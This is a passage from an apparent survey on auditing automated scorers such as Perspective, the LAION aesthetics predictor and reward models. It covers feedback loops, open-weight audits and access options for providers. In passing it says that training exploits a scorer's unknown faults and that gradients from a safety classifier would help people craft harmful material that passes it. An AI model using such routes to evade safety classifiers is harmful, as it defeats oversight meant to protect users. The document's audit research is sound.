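Many of these papers report disparities. Perspective, for example, flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often and misses some hatred of marginalised groups. Hartmann and colleagues call such disparities "measurable but not explicable". A scorer might flag too many harmless texts in a dialect because of who labelled the training data, what instructions the labellers had, or which texts they saw. Jigsaw didn't document enough about any of these for outsiders to tell which was the cause.

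The survey also found Perspective in use at several stages of developing the same kinds of system, and this reuse can hide its errors. For example, a scorer might wrongly flag 40% of harmless comments in one dialect but only 5% of other harmless comments.

1. Researchers use the scorer's verdicts as labels to train a new toxicity classifier. Of 1,000 harmless comments in the dialect, 400 get the label "toxic".
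2. They test the classifier against the same scorer. On these comments, a classifier that copies every error gets 100%, and one that correctly passes them all gets 60%.
3. A developer uses the scorer to filter the training text for a language model. If the dialect made up 10% of the harmless text, its share falls to 6.6%, and the model learns to use it less.
4. A benchmark grades the model with the same scorer. If the model's answers are all harmless and use the dialect as often as its training text did, the scorer flags 7.3% of them. Without filtering, it would have flagged 8.5%.

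The filter appears to have made the model less toxic, although neither version would have written anything toxic. Conversely, insults that the scorer misses stay in the training text, the model may learn to write them, and the scorer misses them again when it grades the model.

Different groups usually carry out these steps, so each can act reasonably without noticing the loop. Google and DeepMind have reported filtering training text with Perspective, and RealToxicityPrompts and HELM used it for grading. Hartmann and colleagues say their evidence for the loop is qualitative, and they don't estimate how much it has distorted results. Human labels at steps 2 and 4 would expose the errors.

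The archive of 5.9 million scored texts that Hartmann and colleagues published will let researchers keep comparing groups of texts after Perspective closes, but not test a new pair of texts. It covers six attributes, such as insult and threat, and includes 89,483 test sentences from early work on identity terms.

Hartmann and colleagues also set out ten requirements for a replacement, five technical and five about governance. The technical ones are:

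- Every result should name a fixed version of the tool that others can cite.
- The documentation should define what the tool measures and where that definition stops applying.
- The tool should accept context, such as who is speaking and to whom, which can separate a slur from its reclaimed use.
- The score should reflect how far people agree about a text, instead of the model's confidence.
- The developers should test and report accuracy separately for each language.

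On governance, Hartmann and colleagues want the tool to be independent of any company and of the systems it grades, with open weights, training data and labelling rules. They want affected communities to help define toxicity, several institutions to fund the tool, and outside auditors to test it continuously and publish what its maintainers changed in response. They found no existing classifier that meets even the first two technical requirements together, and they don't estimate what a replacement would cost. The language requirement is probably the easiest to meet, and meeting it might have exposed the German problem before customers relied on the scores.

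### What an open scorer adds

Outsiders can learn much more about a scorer when its training data is public, as it is for the LAION aesthetics predictor. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) first audits the predictor's scores, using 6.5, a common threshold in research, as the mark of a high-quality picture. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, only 177 reached the threshold, and none of those showed African, Islamic or ancient Egyptian art. In a collection of paintings, 208 of 214 by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic city scenes, reached it, compared with 1 of 762 by Pablo Picasso. In the predictor's own dataset of web images, pictures with captions that mention women were more likely to reach it than pictures with captions that mention men.

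An API customer could have found the results on art with about 331,000 queries, or nearly four days at one per second. The next step required public records. Taylor and colleagues traced the 428,632 training images to three sources:

| Source | Share of images | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from an English-language contest website | 60% | Members of the site, about 210 ratings per picture |
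| Computer-generated pictures | 34% | 294 AI enthusiasts, the 50 most active giving 87% of the ratings |
| Web images collected to teach the predictor about lettering | 6% | 18 volunteers |

Realistic pictures may do well because most of the training images were photographs. The predictor may also mark down frightening pictures for their subject, a problem few people would think to test for. In the training data, contest members judged each photograph against a theme, and photographs for themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor's developer combined these ratings with the others as if all of them measured beauty on one scale.

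Taylor and colleagues present these origins only as possible explanations. But other researchers can test them, for instance by training a new predictor without the contest photographs and checking whether Picasso's scores rise. Nobody outside Google can run such an experiment on Perspective. Open weights didn't guarantee good records, though, and Taylor and colleagues located the third source only through an unlisted video they found on LAION's chat server.

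With open weights, researchers can also look for the attributes a scorer responds to without choosing them in advance. Two 2025 papers do this for text reward models with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a very large dictionary. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score comes from a small number of features. A score of 2.1 might consist of +1.5 for a worked explanation, +0.9 for politeness and −0.3 for hedging. A query-only audit would find the politeness bonus only if someone thought to vary politeness. *SAFER* (2025) examines an existing reward model as it processes the preferred and rejected answers in safety data, and identifies the features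 connected with safety. It then tests those features by using them to corrupt or clean up preference data. Feature names are still human guesses, and a feature called "politeness" may also respond to something else.

### Is query access enough?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than queries. Auditors also need access to a model's weights and internal activity, and to information such as its training data, documentation and internal test results, according to the paper. The argument is about AI systems in general, but most of it applies to scorers. There are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so the results depend on which ones the auditor chooses. The auditor also can't use queries to study the parts of a system separately, such as a filter and the network behind it. When an audit finds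 a fault, the scores give little guidance on how to repair it.

Casper and colleagues argue that access to a scorer's weights can help auditors show that a fault is absent. For example, matched pairs can reveal that a scorer treats a dialect unfairly, but they can't rule it out. With the weights, an auditor can train a small classifier to recognise the dialect from the scorer's internal activity. If even a good classifier fails, the scorer probably doesn't represent the dialect, and so can't penalise it even in texts nobody has tried. They acknowledge that these methods are still imperfect.

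Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more positive about queries. They treat query access as the minimum for any audit and give several reasons why it is valuable:

- A score is direct evidence of what the system does, while a skewed training set only suggests what it might do.
- The same test still works after the provider retrains or replaces the model.
- Queries are cheap enough for continuous checks and don't expose trade secrets.

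Cen and Alur also suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that a text and its translation get the same score, and decides beforehand how much evidence would overturn it. This makes it easier to see what access an audit needs. Matched translations are enough to reject that presumption for Perspective, but they couldn't show whether Jigsaw had tested German properly before release, however many the auditor used. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or working practices, and that auditors often need extra information, but they doubt that auditors often need access to the whole training process.

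The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Queries are enough to check a specific claim about a scorer's behaviour, and they are better evidence for this than documents. But they are a poor way to find unknown faults or explain known ones. Unknown faults matter most to a developer about to train on a scorer, because training tends to produce outputs that exploit them.

### What a provider could open

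A provider doesn't have to choose between returning bare scores and publishing everything.

The provider could offer a gradient endpoint, which returns the score together with its gradient. Customers could then see which parts of a picture affect its score and use the more efficient training methods described earlier. The gradient covers only small changes around one picture, so it wouldn't show where a bias came from. The main risk to the provider is that someone copies the scorer. Because the LAION predictor is linear, for instance, anyone with CLIP could recover its 768 weights from exact scores for 769 suitably varied pictures, or from one or two gradients. A larger network would be much harder to copy, but each gradient would still reveal far more than a score. Gradients from a safety classifier would also help people craft harmful material that passes, so this option suits aesthetic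 scorers better.

Supervised access to the weights would reveal more. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that let auditors run their own analyses without being able to copy the model, and secure rooms at the developer's offices, which they compare to inspections of nuclear facilities. Auditors could examine the scorer's internal features, fine-tune it, and perhaps find out why German scores cluster at certain values. The provider would have to pay for staff and security, and a leak could expose the model. Casper and colleagues argue that contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, like those in financial auditing, could make auditors little more likely to leak the model than the developer's own employees. Customers would still have to trust the auditors' report and couldn't use this access for training.

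Publishing the training data and labelling instructions would help outsiders explain disparities, as it did with the LAION predictor. Outsiders can also learn from partial documents. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the partly available labelling scheme accepted either condition alone, so a rude joke that drove nobody away could count as toxic. Jigsaw also adjusted the scores to an even mix of toxic and non-toxic comments, according to its documentation. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in that mix, it means about an 11% chance on a forum where 5% of comments are toxic.

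If the provider publishes the data, rivals could train on it, and the texts or details about the raters could expose private information. The provider could avoid much of this risk by publishing only a summary of who the raters were, what languages they spoke and what instructions they had. With a language-model judge, the customer usually writes the grading instructions, so the missing information is mostly about how the provider trained the underlying model.

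Fixed versions let other researchers repeat an audit and let customers rely on it for longer, though they reveal nothing about how the scorer works inside. But the provider has to keep old models running, and people can keep exploiting flaws that a newer version has fixed. A cheaper alternative is to return a version number with every score, without having to keep old versions available. When Nogara and colleagues scored their tweets in 2022 and 2023, Perspective gave them no version number to report. To find out whether Jigsaw has since corrected the German scores, someone has to send the tweets and their translations again before the service closes.
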